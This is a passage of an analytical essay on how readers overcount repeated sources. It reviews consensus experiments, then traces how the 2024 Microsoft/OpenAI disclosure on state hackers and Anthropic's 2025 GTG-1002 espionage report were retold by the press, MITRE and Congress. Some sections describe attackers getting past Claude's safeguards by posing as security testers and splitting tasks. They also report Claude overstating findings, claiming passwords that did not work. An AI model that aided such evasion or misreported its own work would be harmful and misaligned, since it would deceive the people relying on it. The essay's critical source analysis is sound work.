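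Another of these experiments, with 401 people, resembles a partner briefing. Participants heard only from the last of three informants, after the others had whispered to her. In one version the informants passed on the colours of all the balls seen so far, and in another they passed on only which container they favoured. The last informant has three balls' worth of evidence if she hears the colours but only about one if she hears the preferences, because an informant may favour one container even when a ball pointed to the other. Participants did not reliably treat the two versions differently (0.25). Readers may likewise give the same credit to a security firm that has read a provider's logs as to one that has heard only the provider's conclusion.

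When all the informants had looked at the same ball, participants also put more trust in three who each spoke than in one who spoke for the group (0.52). Some of that extra trust is reasonable if informants occasionally misreport what they saw, just as a second analyst can catch the first one's misreading of the same logs.

Mercier and Miton (2019), in *Utilizing simple cues to informational dependency*, argue that people respond to signs of dependence that were present and reliable during human evolution, and not to others. In one of their scenarios, friends criticise a restaurant and either cite no source or say that Peter told them it was disappointing. Participants gave the friends' opinions less weight when they all came from Peter. But Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Social influence and informational independence*, point out that friends who don't mention Peter sound as if they have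 eaten at the restaurant, so participants may simply have preferred experience to hearsay. A fairer comparison would use three friends who had each heard about the restaurant from a different person.

### Blindness to copying, or trust in vetting?

The Yousif results have two main readings. People may notice that the sources overlap but fail to take this into account when they judge the claim. Or they may take it into account sensibly. If four journalists all choose the same economist, perhaps she is the best one to ask, and her opinion deserves more weight than that of an economist only one journalist called. Coady makes the same point about followers who know a forecaster's record.

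Yousif and colleagues tried to rule out the second reading by using the student essays, since students can't verify an economic forecast. They acknowledge that this didn't quite work, because participants could still assume the students had all picked the most persuasive source.

An experiment can separate these readings by varying whether the people repeating a claim chose their source or had it assigned to them. If four people chose the same source, it may be a good one, but if a coin toss assigned it to them, their agreement is no evidence of its quality. Readers who give weight to copies because they assume the people repeating the claim vetted the source should therefore discount those copies heavily when the assignment was random.

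Sulik and colleagues tested this with 200 Mechanical Turk workers, who predicted mayoral elections in fictional towns before and after seeing the predictions of five cartoon residents. The residents got all their information from television. In one trial four of the five watched the same channel, and in another only two did. The researchers told some participants that the residents had chosen the channel they trusted most, and told others that each resident's channel was random.

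Neither difference had a detectable effect. The outcome was how far participants moved towards the residents' opinion, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Sharing a channel changed that fraction by about 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.04), and the way the residents got their channels also changed it by about 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11). This counts against vetting as the main explanation. Tiredness from long articles is also an unlikely explanation, because the display was simple and pictorial. The result doesn't settle the matter, because the vetting account mainly predicts that choice will matter more when many residents share a channel, and the test was of choice's overall effect. A resident's favourite channel also may not be the one with the best information about a local election.

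A third possibility is that people give independent sources too little credit. Two economists who agree may have used the same government statistics, so a careful reader might hesitate to count them as two sources. *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, 2022) proposed that the illusion arises when people are unsure whether the original sources were independent. According to *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), published by the researchers' university, UNSW, the team repeated a version of the tax study and told some of the people who read several sources that these had used different data and methods. Those people were more convinced than people who had read one repeated source.

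The team got the same result with invented posts reporting election polls, first with 200 participants and then with 365. People trusted several polls more than one repeated poll when they understood that the pollsters had worked separately. Even then, they gave the repeated poll some extra credit. The researchers suggest that familiar claims may feel truer, or that readers may take frequent citation as a sign of quality. The second explanation has some direct support. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in earlier studies who explained their answers often described the repeated source as especially credible because so many others had cited it. So some people do reason this way, though they may have thought of the reason only when asked.

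### More copies, and differences between readers

Four articles is a small number compared with the coverage of a major AI company's report. Connor Desai and colleagues tested a larger number by showing participants up to ten positive posts about genetically modified crops, plus one negative post. The positive posts came from different news outlets and cited either a new expert each time or the same one throughout. Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first four positive posts. After that, it kept rising among participants who saw different experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. The experiment had 132 participants. A second experiment, with 146 participants and mostly negative posts, found the same pattern. The *Bayes factors*, likelihood ratios for comparing statistical models, were about 7 and 38 in favour of a real divergence.

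These results are more encouraging than Yousif's, but only partly. Readers who saw the same expert repeated stopped becoming more confident, but they kept the confidence they had gained from the early copies. The researchers also excluded participants whose memory tests suggested they hadn't grasped how many experts there were, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. The levelling off also may not mean that people were reasoning about sources, because in other experiments repetition alone stopped increasing belief in trivia statements after five to ten repetitions.

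People also differ widely in how much source independence affects them. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, had 75 people each judge 60 claims before and after reading four social media posts. Each poster cited a source and explained how it had persuaded them. A typical participant's belief moved 23 points further when four posts with different sources agreed than when the posts split two against two. But on average, independent sources moved beliefs only 2 points further than a shared source did. About 70% of participants showed no sensitivity to whether sources were independent. Another 22% found independent sources more convincing, typically by 9 points, and 8% found the shared source more convincing by the same amount.

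*How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, the version published in Psychological Science, reports on 78 American adults and likewise found that most were insensitive to whether sources were independent. The 2024 results also cast doubt on Yousif and colleagues' explanation for the bear stories, because independence mattered about as little for knowable claims as for unknowable ones. However, the original sources were mostly news organisations and universities, even for events that somebody could have witnessed, so the study didn't really repeat the situation of a student who saw a bear.

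### What this suggests about readers of cyber reports

None of these experiments used reports about hacking. The participants were online workers and a few students, not intelligence analysts, who have more time, training and reason to be careful. But the officials who relied on Curveball were professionals too.

The experiments also made the task unusually easy, because the articles named their sources. Outside the laboratory, readers often have to find the shared origin themselves. For example, UNSW's page mentions that over 80% of climate-denial blogs repeat claims from one self-described polar bear expert. Papers by Yousif and colleagues and by Connor Desai and colleagues give nearly the same figure. All three seem to be repeating the result of one study of 45 blogs, which the two papers cite but the university's page doesn't. A reader who saw only the percentage in each could mistake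 it for three separate findings.

The results may transfer better to some component claims than to others. A claim such as "The mail server was down on Tuesday" resembles the bear example, and readers probably understand that ten articles quoting one administrator add little to what he saw. An estimate of how much of an attack the AI carried out is closer to the economic forecast, where people gave copies almost as much weight as independent sources. This is a guess, because the difference between knowable and unknowable claims did not hold across 60 topics.

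The experiments also don't show how much readers should discount cyber reports that share an origin. A security company might have checked a provider's finding against its own data before repeating it, which a student writing an essay on Swedish tax couldn't do.

The best-supported advice for people who write such reports is to explain how each source got its evidence. In the UNSW work, this helped readers give independent sources the weight they deserved. There is less reason to think that naming a shared source will stop readers from overcounting it, since readers of the Yousif articles did so even though the articles named the source.

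Many people now read a language model's summary instead of the documents themselves. None of these experiments tested whether a model that answers from several documents discounts copies of one source, and we can't infer that from the results for people. A researcher could easily adapt the Yousif design by giving a model the same five articles, changing only the experts they cite, and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the claim. Asking the model whether copies should count for less wouldn't be enough, because many people in the fourth experiment answered that question correctly and may still have overcounted the copies.

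A second model is an imperfect check on the first because models can share errors. Connor Desai and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro classify participants' written explanations. Both models' classifications indicated that participants preferred independent sources, but both models were reading the same answers, like several analysts working from one set of logs.

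## What did Microsoft and OpenAI each see in February 2024?

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a blog post about five hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. The companies linked the groups to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China, and said that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Bob Rotsted, who led cybersecurity threat intelligence at OpenAI, said this was one of the first times, if not the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how attackers used its technology. His remark appears in a Reuters story that Deccan Herald ran as *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its*.

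Microsoft knew about the groups, and OpenAI had the logs. Because the companies had different evidence, whether one company's post confirms the other's depends on the specific claim.

### From Microsoft's leads to OpenAI's accounts

Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups at the time, including 160 that it linked to governments. Microsoft wrote that its post described activity "collected from known threat actor infrastructure", meaning the servers, domains and accounts that a group works from. Its analysts had identified this infrastructure and then shared the activity with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) gives the same order of events. OpenAI wrote that it had acted on "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft" and referred readers to Microsoft's post for technical details.

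The sequence was probably this:

1. Microsoft identified infrastructure belonging to groups it already tracked.
2. It collected activity from that infrastructure, some of which pointed to the use of language models.
3. It passed the information to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI searched for matching accounts and found some for all five groups.
5. One or both companies examined what the account holders had asked the models.
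6. OpenAI closed the accounts, and both companies published.

The first three steps come from Microsoft's post, and OpenAI's post supports the third and the last. The fourth is an inference from OpenAI's statement that it had terminated the accounts it identified.

The fifth step is the least clear. OpenAI held the logs, but its post has only one sentence per group, while Microsoft published a full profile of each. Microsoft also wrote that it had itself observed one group asking for possibly malicious code, and that the model had refused. Neither company explained how Microsoft knew about the prompts. OpenAI may have sent Microsoft the prompts or a summary of them, in which case Microsoft was repeating OpenAI's information. Or Microsoft may have had some logs of its own, since it sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

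The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, concluded that the companies could only have known all this by spying on chat sessions. A commenter suggested that Microsoft might have found the hackers by other means and only then noticed that they were using language models. Microsoft's blog post supports the commenter's account of where the search began. But Schneier quoted a different Microsoft publication from the same day, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), which doesn't include the sentence about known infrastructure. He was still right that somebody must have looked at the sessions, or at records of them, to know what the hackers had asked.

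### Comparing the two accounts

The table compares the two blog posts on how each group used the models.

| Group and country | Both companies | Only Microsoft | Only OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (Russia) | Research on satellite communication protocols and radar imaging; help with scripts | Possible relevance to the war in Ukraine; the kinds of script | Nothing of substance |
| Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Finding defence experts and organisations; understanding published software flaws; basic scripts; drafts for phishing | The name of one flaw, "Follina"; a focus on North Korea and its nuclear programme | A wider focus on the Asia-Pacific region |
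| Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | Help with app and web code; phishing emails; ways to evade detection | Emails posing as a development agency or luring feminists to a website; attempts to get code that evades detection | Nothing of substance |
| Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Research on cybersecurity tools; scripts; text for deceiving targets | Translation; commands typical of an attacker already inside a system | Research on various companies |
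| Salmon Typhoon (China) | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and other hackers; coding help; ways to hide things on a computer | Use throughout 2023; the model's refusals | That the things to hide were processes, i.e. running programs |

Nearly all the extra detail comes from Microsoft. OpenAI's few additions suggest that its staff worked from more than Microsoft's finished text, but the additions are so small that they could be loose paraphrase.

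The policy sections are even more alike. Both companies promised to "take appropriate action to disrupt their activities", with a one-letter difference in the verb, and gave the same three examples in the same order. Their sentences on sharing information and informing the public also match closely. The companies evidently coordinated their drafts, so the similar wording isn't evidence that two teams reached the same conclusion separately.

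### What each component claim rests on

Neither post claims that AI helped anyone break into a particular organisation. Microsoft wrote that its research with OpenAI "has not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs [large language models] we monitor closely". The story therefore had no named victim who could support or contradict it.

The attribution comes from Microsoft. OpenAI used Microsoft's names for all five groups and gave no reasons of its own for linking them to governments. Its post is therefore not independent evidence that, for example, Crimson Sandstorm has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

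OpenAI was the better source on the use of AI. It could check directly in its logs whether an account holder had asked for a phishing email, and it had little reason to falsely claim that it had state-backed customers. The best-supported claim in the disclosure is the narrow one that certain accounts made certain requests.

The logs are less informative about how much the models helped, because they record the model's answers but not what the hackers did with them or whether the hackers could have managed without them. OpenAI wrote that the activity was consistent with earlier tests by outside security experts, who had found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. Those tests assessed the model in general, not its use by these five groups, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, told Reuters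 that the hackers had used the technology "like any other user", which is at least consistent with the requests the companies described.

The link between an account and a group depends on information from both companies, including identifiers that Microsoft shared. Neither company said what those identifiers were. An email address that the hackers had registered would be good evidence. A network address would be weaker, because other people might use the same rented server. Microsoft's profile of Forest Blizzard now links to a later report on compromised routers in homes and small offices. If the hackers route traffic through such a router, its owner could open ChatGPT from the same network address. OpenAI would then find a real account with real prompts, but both companies would wrongly attribute it to the hackers.

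### Was OpenAI's check a real second look?

Microsoft announced a set of principles on the same day, one of which covers attackers who use another company's AI. Microsoft promised to notify that company and share the relevant data, so that the company could "independently verify our findings" and act under its own policies. The hotel Wi-Fi campaign of 2026 also raises the question of what the notified company can verify.

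OpenAI's search was arguably a test of this kind. OpenAI had data that Microsoft couldn't get by tracking servers, and it might have found no account, or an account used only for purposes unrelated to cyberattacks. For some groups, the prompts also matched what Microsoft already knew. Emerald Sleet had been impersonating universities and charities to elicit comments from experts on North Korea, and it used its accounts to ask the model to identify such experts.

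But OpenAI searched for accounts matching Microsoft's identifiers, and most of what it found was ordinary. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 80% of the matching accounts belong to the hackers, which is odds of 4 to 1. One user asks for help with a broken script. If other people who might share the identifier are as likely as the hackers to ask this, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the user is a hacker stays at 80%. Another user asks for a phishing email in the name of a development agency. If a hacker is 20 times as likely as anyone else to ask for that, the odds rise to 80 to 1, or about 99%. Even then, OpenAI has learned only that the user is a phisher, and it still relies on Microsoft to identify the government he works for. If Microsoft's analysts also read the same prompts, the limit on analysts who share data would apply to their agreement with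 OpenAI.

A legitimate researcher might also ask for a list of experts on North Korea. Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine.

The principle describes what Microsoft intends to do, and neither company reported the result of the check in this case. The most useful figure would be how many of Microsoft's leads OpenAI examined and rejected. If OpenAI had rejected half of them, its acceptance of the rest would be some evidence that those leads were sound. Burt and Rotsted would not tell Reuters how many accounts OpenAI had suspended.

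The five groups are also a limited guide to hackers in general, because they were selected. Microsoft called them a "sample" that best represented the techniques it wanted the industry to track. A state-backed group that Microsoft had never identified could have used ChatGPT every day without appearing in either post, unless OpenAI found it some other way.

Microsoft and OpenAI were close commercial partners. Pashankar (2024), in *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations*, put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion. Microsoft's same-day publication also advertised Copilot for Security, an AI assistant that Microsoft said had made test subjects 44% more accurate and 26% faster at security tasks. These commercial interests don't make the findings false, and the partnership may be why Microsoft could share sensitive leads so readily. But the partnership also made each company's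 endorsement of the other's account predictable, so the endorsements add little evidence.

### How the press retold it

Microsoft wrote that neither it nor OpenAI had yet seen any "particularly novel or unique" techniques. Some headlines were much stronger. ITPro wrote in its headline that the two companies had warned of state-backed hackers using generative AI "en masse" for cyberattacks, although the article began by saying that the groups were "attempting to use" AI. The companies didn't say how many accounts were involved, so nobody outside them could know whether the use was widespread. Dark Reading's *Microsoft, OpenAI* (2024) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft, OpenAI Confirm Nation-States are Weaponizing Generative AI in Cyber-Attacks* used "Weaponizing" in their headlines, though the articles were fairly careful. The word "Confirm" is also misleading. Western officials had been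 giving general warnings since 2023, but the two companies were reporting their own findings, which nobody had confirmed.

Other changes were in the articles themselves. Microsoft had written that Emerald Sleet's recent operations relied on phishing emails and, separately, that the group had asked language models for text it would probably use in phishing. ITPro combined these into recent operations "using AI-enhanced spear-phishing emails" against experts on North Korea, reporting a probable use as an attack that had taken place. It also dated Salmon Typhoon's use of the models to 2024 instead of 2023.

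A forecast changed in a similar way. Microsoft wrote in its same-day publication that it "anticipates" more sophisticated deception, including deepfakes and voice cloning. Bajak (2024), in the Associated Press article *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, reported this as Microsoft's expectation. DeusM's *Microsoft, OpenAI* then said that the companies had listed specific attacks "leading to better deepfakes and voice cloning". Neither company had reported any deepfake by the five groups.

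At least one of the errors was reassuring. Pashankar wrote that, according to Microsoft, no significant attacks had included language models. Microsoft had said only that it hadn't identified any significant attacks using the models it monitored closely. Its statement would still be true if the hackers had used a model they ran themselves.

Several outlets merged the two companies' evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024) credited both with details about Forest Blizzard's targets that only Microsoft had published. It also added defence to the industries that Charcoal Typhoon was known to attack. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* was more careful and named Microsoft as a major investor in OpenAI, but it wrote that "the companies said they observed" the groups. Cyber Daily's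 *OpenAI bans state-sponsored hacker accounts* (2024) correctly reported that OpenAI acted after it received intelligence from Microsoft.

Inconsistent naming added to the confusion. Microsoft's Emerald Sleet "overlaps with" groups that other researchers call Kimsuky and Velvet Chollima, so the names cover much of the same activity but perhaps not all of it. The Associated Press called the group Kimsuky, and Pashankar called it Velvet Chollima. Someone comparing that week's articles could count three North Korean groups, or assume that the researchers who track Kimsuky had reported its use of AI themselves.

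News stories also quoted outside experts. Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni told Dark Reading that hackers were probably using models to write malware faster but weren't doing anything new yet. His opinion was sensible, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft identified the five groups correctly.

### How others cited it later

Later writers credited different companies with the discovery. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, credited OpenAI with catching the hackers and called the announcement "very tangible evidence" of misuse. *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, a June 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, credited Microsoft. Someone who read both could easily think they described two separate discoveries.

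With the disclosure, Microsoft also proposed a vocabulary of nine ways in which attackers might use language models, and said it was working with MITRE, which keeps the public catalogue of attack methods. Only five of the nine appear in Microsoft's profiles of the groups. The other four include crafting payloads (the harmful code that an attack delivers) and bypassing security features such as two-factor authentication. The list also omits two categories that Microsoft did match to groups, technical translation and help with operating commands. Microsoft said the list drew partly on "other potential misuse", but Campus Technology's *Microsoft, OpenAI Shut Down State-Sponsored Hackers Using OpenAI LLMs* presented all nine as tactics "used by nation-state groups".

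MITRE now has a single broad entry called "Artificial Intelligence", which covers reconnaissance, basic scripts, deceptive messages, research on software flaws and payloads. MITRE uses the word "may" throughout, so it doesn't claim that anyone has done all of these things. But it doesn't separate the uses Microsoft had seen from those Microsoft had only thought possible. The description has two numbered references, which may not be independent sources because both may lead back to the February 2024 disclosure.

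Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) reuses the 2024 finding about Emerald Sleet's research on the Follina flaw as an example of how attackers use AI. It credits the collaboration with OpenAI but does not say when the observation was made. Someone who cites both the 2024 post and the 2026 report for this example is citing one observation twice.

### What the companies have published since

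Most of the 2026 report is about newer activity. Microsoft wrote that attackers mainly used language models to produce text, code and media, while people still chose the targets and made the decisions. It had seen early experiments with agents but no large-scale use. Its main cases were North Koreans who used AI to get hired for remote IT jobs under false identities, and a group it calls Coral Sleet. Coral Sleet's malware contained emojis and chatty comments, which Microsoft took as signs that a model had helped write the code. Other firms that have the malware can inspect these features, which they couldn't do with the 2024 prompts. The report also includes sample prompts, such as a request for a hundred Greek names, but Microsoft introduced that one as the type of prompt attackers "might use", so it shouldn't be quoted as an extract from a log.

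The headlines again overstated the findings. SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon* (2026) has some basis, because Microsoft described uses of AI at every stage of an attack. In many of those uses, however, a human operator was using the model to do research or fix errors.

OpenAI now regularly publishes its own cases. In June 2025 it described a Russian-speaking malware developer's operation, which it named ScopeCreep, and it has since republished the case as *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). According to The Record's *OpenAI takes down ChatGPT accounts linked to state-backed hacking, disinformation*, the developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code. Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops* reported OpenAI's statement that his use of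 its models had given it the chance to spot the operation early. In 2024, the investigation had instead started with infrastructure that Microsoft was watching.

In October 2025, OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that attackers were mostly improving their existing tactics. Attackers were also using several companies' models, so investigators at any one company got "just a glimpse" of their activity, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI could also have been seeing only a small part of the five groups' work in 2024, which matters for the conclusion that year that they gained little.

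Other organisations continue to repeat OpenAI's disclosures. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026) is an incident database entry from August about propaganda, not hacking. It carries the OECD's name, along with a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views and a summary marked as AI-generated.

These later reports make it more believable that state-backed hackers were using ChatGPT in 2023, but they don't test whether the accounts OpenAI closed in February 2024 belonged to the five groups.

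### Has anyone else confirmed the 2024 findings?

No one outside the partnership is known to have confirmed the claim. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed "groundless smears and accusations", and Russian, North Korean and Iranian officials didn't immediately respond. China would probably have denied the claim whether or not it was true, so the denial is hardly evidence.

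The lack of support from security firms and governments isn't strong evidence against the findings either, because the posts don't list account names, network addresses or file hashes that others could look for in their own systems. To check the central claim, an outsider would need access to OpenAI's logs and Microsoft's identifiers, or a computer seized from one of the groups with the chat history still on it.

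## Who has confirmed Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report?

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and that the model had done most of the work. The story has since appeared in dozens of press articles, an incident database, two letters from members of Congress, MITRE's catalogue and the record of a House hearing. Almost all the citations in these documents lead back to Anthropic. Neither letter cites evidence collected by the government.

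### The claims and the evidence for them

Anthropic published the case as a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and as a shorter web article with the same title. In the report, the company wrote that it had detected the group in mid-September and labelled it GTG-1002. The attackers had built a program that ran Claude Code and connected it to ordinary hacking tools. A human operator entered a target, and the program had Claude scan the target's systems, look for weaknesses and write code to exploit one. Claude then waited for a human to approve the break-in. Afterwards it tested stolen passwords, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

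The table splits this account into component claims.

| Component claim | Evidence in the November report | What Anthropic left out |
|---|---|---|
| The group targeted about 30 organisations | Claude's usage records; four kinds of target (technology, finance, chemicals, government) | Names and countries |
| A handful of intrusions succeeded | A statement that the investigation "validated" them; short descriptions of what Claude did inside | The exact number, the method of validation, any word from a victim |
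| The Chinese state sponsored the group | None | The grounds for the judgement |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Request rates and volumes; activity patterns; two example timelines | The calculation and the logs |

The report also contains no indicators of compromise, so a company that suspected it was a victim had nothing to search for.

Claude's errors make it harder to confirm that some intrusions succeeded. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings", for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A log entry in which Claude reports a successful break-in is therefore poor evidence that one happened. The raw replies from the target's servers are better evidence, and Anthropic may have used them to find out which passwords were false. The organisations it warned may also have replied, but Anthropic didn't report any responses. Its investigators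 used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data. That is understandable with so much material, but it means that the model under investigation helped to interpret the evidence, and the report doesn't explain how people checked its work.

### Why Anthropic blamed China

The full report gives no reason for linking the group to the Chinese state, and the web article adds only that Anthropic had "high confidence". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous model capabilities, gave reasons a month later in written testimony for a House hearing on 17 December 2025. The testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham cited technical evidence from the network that the attackers used to hide their location. He also wrote that their targets matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party, and that the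 operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

The working hours are suggestive, but China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, and a careful attacker can fake a schedule. Holidays are more distinctive, but the offensive activity Anthropic described lasted less than a month, so there can't have been many, and Graham didn't name them. Both signs also fit people in China who don't work for its government. The overlap in targets depends on other organisations' earlier conclusions about Chinese spying, much as Anthropic's later case against Midnight Blizzard depended on Western intelligence agencies. The evidence from the network could be much stronger, particularly if a known Chinese group had used the same network, but Anthropic hasn't published it, so nobody outside the company can judge.

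### What does 80 to 90% measure?

Anthropic has described the 80 to 90% figure in several ways. According to the full report, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" and humans contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". The web article says AI performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign". Graham wrote that Claude had automated that share of the campaign's tasks, and told the committee that it was a share of work that had previously required humans. He also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager.

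The human share of the work depends on whether an analyst counts minutes or important decisions. In one of the report's example timelines, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The operator's share of the combined time could be from 1% to 14%. In the other example, Claude extracts a database in two to six hours and the operator reviews the results in five to 20 minutes, which gives the same range. The human share of important decisions would be larger, because people chose the targets and decided when to break in, when to use stolen passwords and what to take.

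The figure apparently excludes building the framework. Anthropic also found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying, and its logs would not include that work unless those teams also used Claude. Claude could therefore have done much less than 90% of the whole operation, even if it did 90% of what Anthropic saw.

Anthropic also argued that the pace of the attack "proves" that an autonomous model was at work. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to type each one. But that speed doesn't show how much Claude decided, because a program can send requests quickly while following a fixed plan. By Anthropic's account, the attackers' software kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. The logs would presumably show which choices Claude made, but the report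 doesn't quote them.

The web article originally gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The mistake helps trace the story, because an article with the uncorrected figure almost certainly took it, directly or indirectly, from the first version.

### More detail from the same source

In June 2026, Anthropic staff published a fuller account of the group's methods in a study of 832 banned accounts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Claude exploited a *server-side request forgery*, a flaw that lets an outsider make a web server send requests for them, to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud network. There it collected login keys and access tokens,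 some from Amazon's service for storing such secrets, and used them to move between systems. It then compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and a human directed the final download.

This account fits the November report, which had already mentioned the same kind of flaw. It is also specific enough that the victim could probably recognise itself. But it comes from the same company and, presumably, the same logs, so it isn't a second source.

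Even Anthropic's own description of the campaign changed. Guru and colleagues wrote that the group had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets", while the November report said the attackers had reached the systems of technology corporations and government agencies. "Critical infrastructure" may be another description of one of those companies, or it may be a new claim. In one passage, they also dated the disruption of the campaign to November 2025, although Anthropic had banned the accounts in September and announced the case in November. A reader who found both dates might think there were two campaigns.

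### MITRE's entry and the incident database

MITRE's catalogue entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* (C0062) lists 26 techniques that the attackers used. In the machine-readable version of the entry, all 26 cite only Anthropic's November report. The web page has a second reference, but it supports only the introductory summary.

MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, describing the group as a "likely China nexus" actor. But it presents the attack itself as established fact, in sentences such as "the adversary used Claude Code to create a local backdoor account". A reader has to follow the reference number to learn that the account comes from one company.

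MITRE also had to interpret the report to fit it into its categories, and some of its interpretations go beyond the source. Anthropic wrote that the attackers ran commands on dedicated testing systems. MITRE filed this under "Compromise Infrastructure: Server", which suggests that the attackers had hijacked someone else's machines, but Anthropic hadn't claimed that. MITRE also wrote that the stolen data left "over Claude". The November report describes Claude downloading data to a local system, and in the June account the attackers used curl, an ordinary file-transfer program that the framework let Claude operate. An analyst who cites MITRE for either point would be citing a small inference that MITRE made itself.

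MITRE's entry doesn't seem to reflect Anthropic's June account. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques and named three that the entry doesn't list, including remote logins over SSH, a standard way to control another computer. They also wrote that Anthropic was talking to MITRE about adding categories for autonomous behaviour by AI. MITRE may have good reasons to add them, but a category based on GTG-1002 would relay Anthropic's account once more.

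The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, files the case as incident 1263 and links 34 reports to it. In the copy of the entry kept by Longterm Wiki's *Incident Database*, the editors hedge Anthropic's account, writing that the company "reportedly" identified a campaign by a "purported" Chinese state-linked group, which "allegedly" got around Claude's safeguards. They also note that the incident's date, 13 November 2025, is the day Anthropic published its findings, not the day of an attack.

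The number 34 measures how much attention the story received. The collection even includes articles mainly about doubts over Anthropic's claims. The wiki's copy is further from the evidence, because it summarises a database of articles about a report that Anthropic based on its own logs.

### How the claim changed in the press

Not all publications attributed the claim to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) attributed both the percentage and the speed to the company. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* and a client alert from the law firm Lowenstein also named Anthropic as the source. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) was less careful about attribution in places, as were two commentaries, Sharma's *The First AI-Powered Cyberattack* for the trade magazine PCQuest and Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks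 Our Detection Model* for the security training organisation SANS.

| Retelling | Credit for the claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | "The company said" | Nothing of substance |
| Lowenstein | Anthropic | Anthropic's "we believe" became "is believed to be" |
| SecureWorld | "Both" Anthropic and The Wall Street Journal | One source may have become two |
| Axios | None for "the first documented case" | A company's belief became a fact |
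| Sharma | Anthropic, for the attribution | The rest became "the verified facts" |
| Lee | The hearing | The targets became "US targets" |

Sharma noted that no government or independent security researcher had publicly confirmed the attribution, but wrote that "the verified facts" showed a significant escalation "regardless of attribution". The facts he listed, such as Claude's part in the reconnaissance and exploitation, also came only from Anthropic. Many readers probably separate these facts from the attribution too, because attribution is difficult and a log sounds like a plain record. Anthropic does have better evidence about Claude's actions than about the Chinese state's involvement, but nobody outside the company had verified either.

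The Wall Street Journal article that SecureWorld mentioned came out on the same day as Anthropic's report. Its reporters might have spoken to a victim or an official, which would add evidence, or they might equally have relied on a briefing and an interview with Anthropic. SecureWorld credited both publications with the same details, including the rate of requests to Claude, which only Anthropic could have measured. The newspaper can't be a second source for those details.

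### What Congress had to go on

On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its letter cites "recent disclosures by Anthropic, combined with public reporting", but the public reporting is the same Wall Street Journal article. One of the letter's twelve footnotes cites that article, and the other eleven lead to Anthropic's report. The committee mostly used phrases such as "according to Anthropic", but it also wrote that the incident "demonstrates" what a state-sponsored attacker can now accomplish.

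In a letter to the White House's National Cyber Director a week later, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) cited only Anthropic for what had happened. They quoted the company as calling the operation "the first documented case" of its kind but left out the preceding words, "what we believe is". They also wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90% of the operation "without any human involvement", whereas Anthropic's report describes people approving the main steps.

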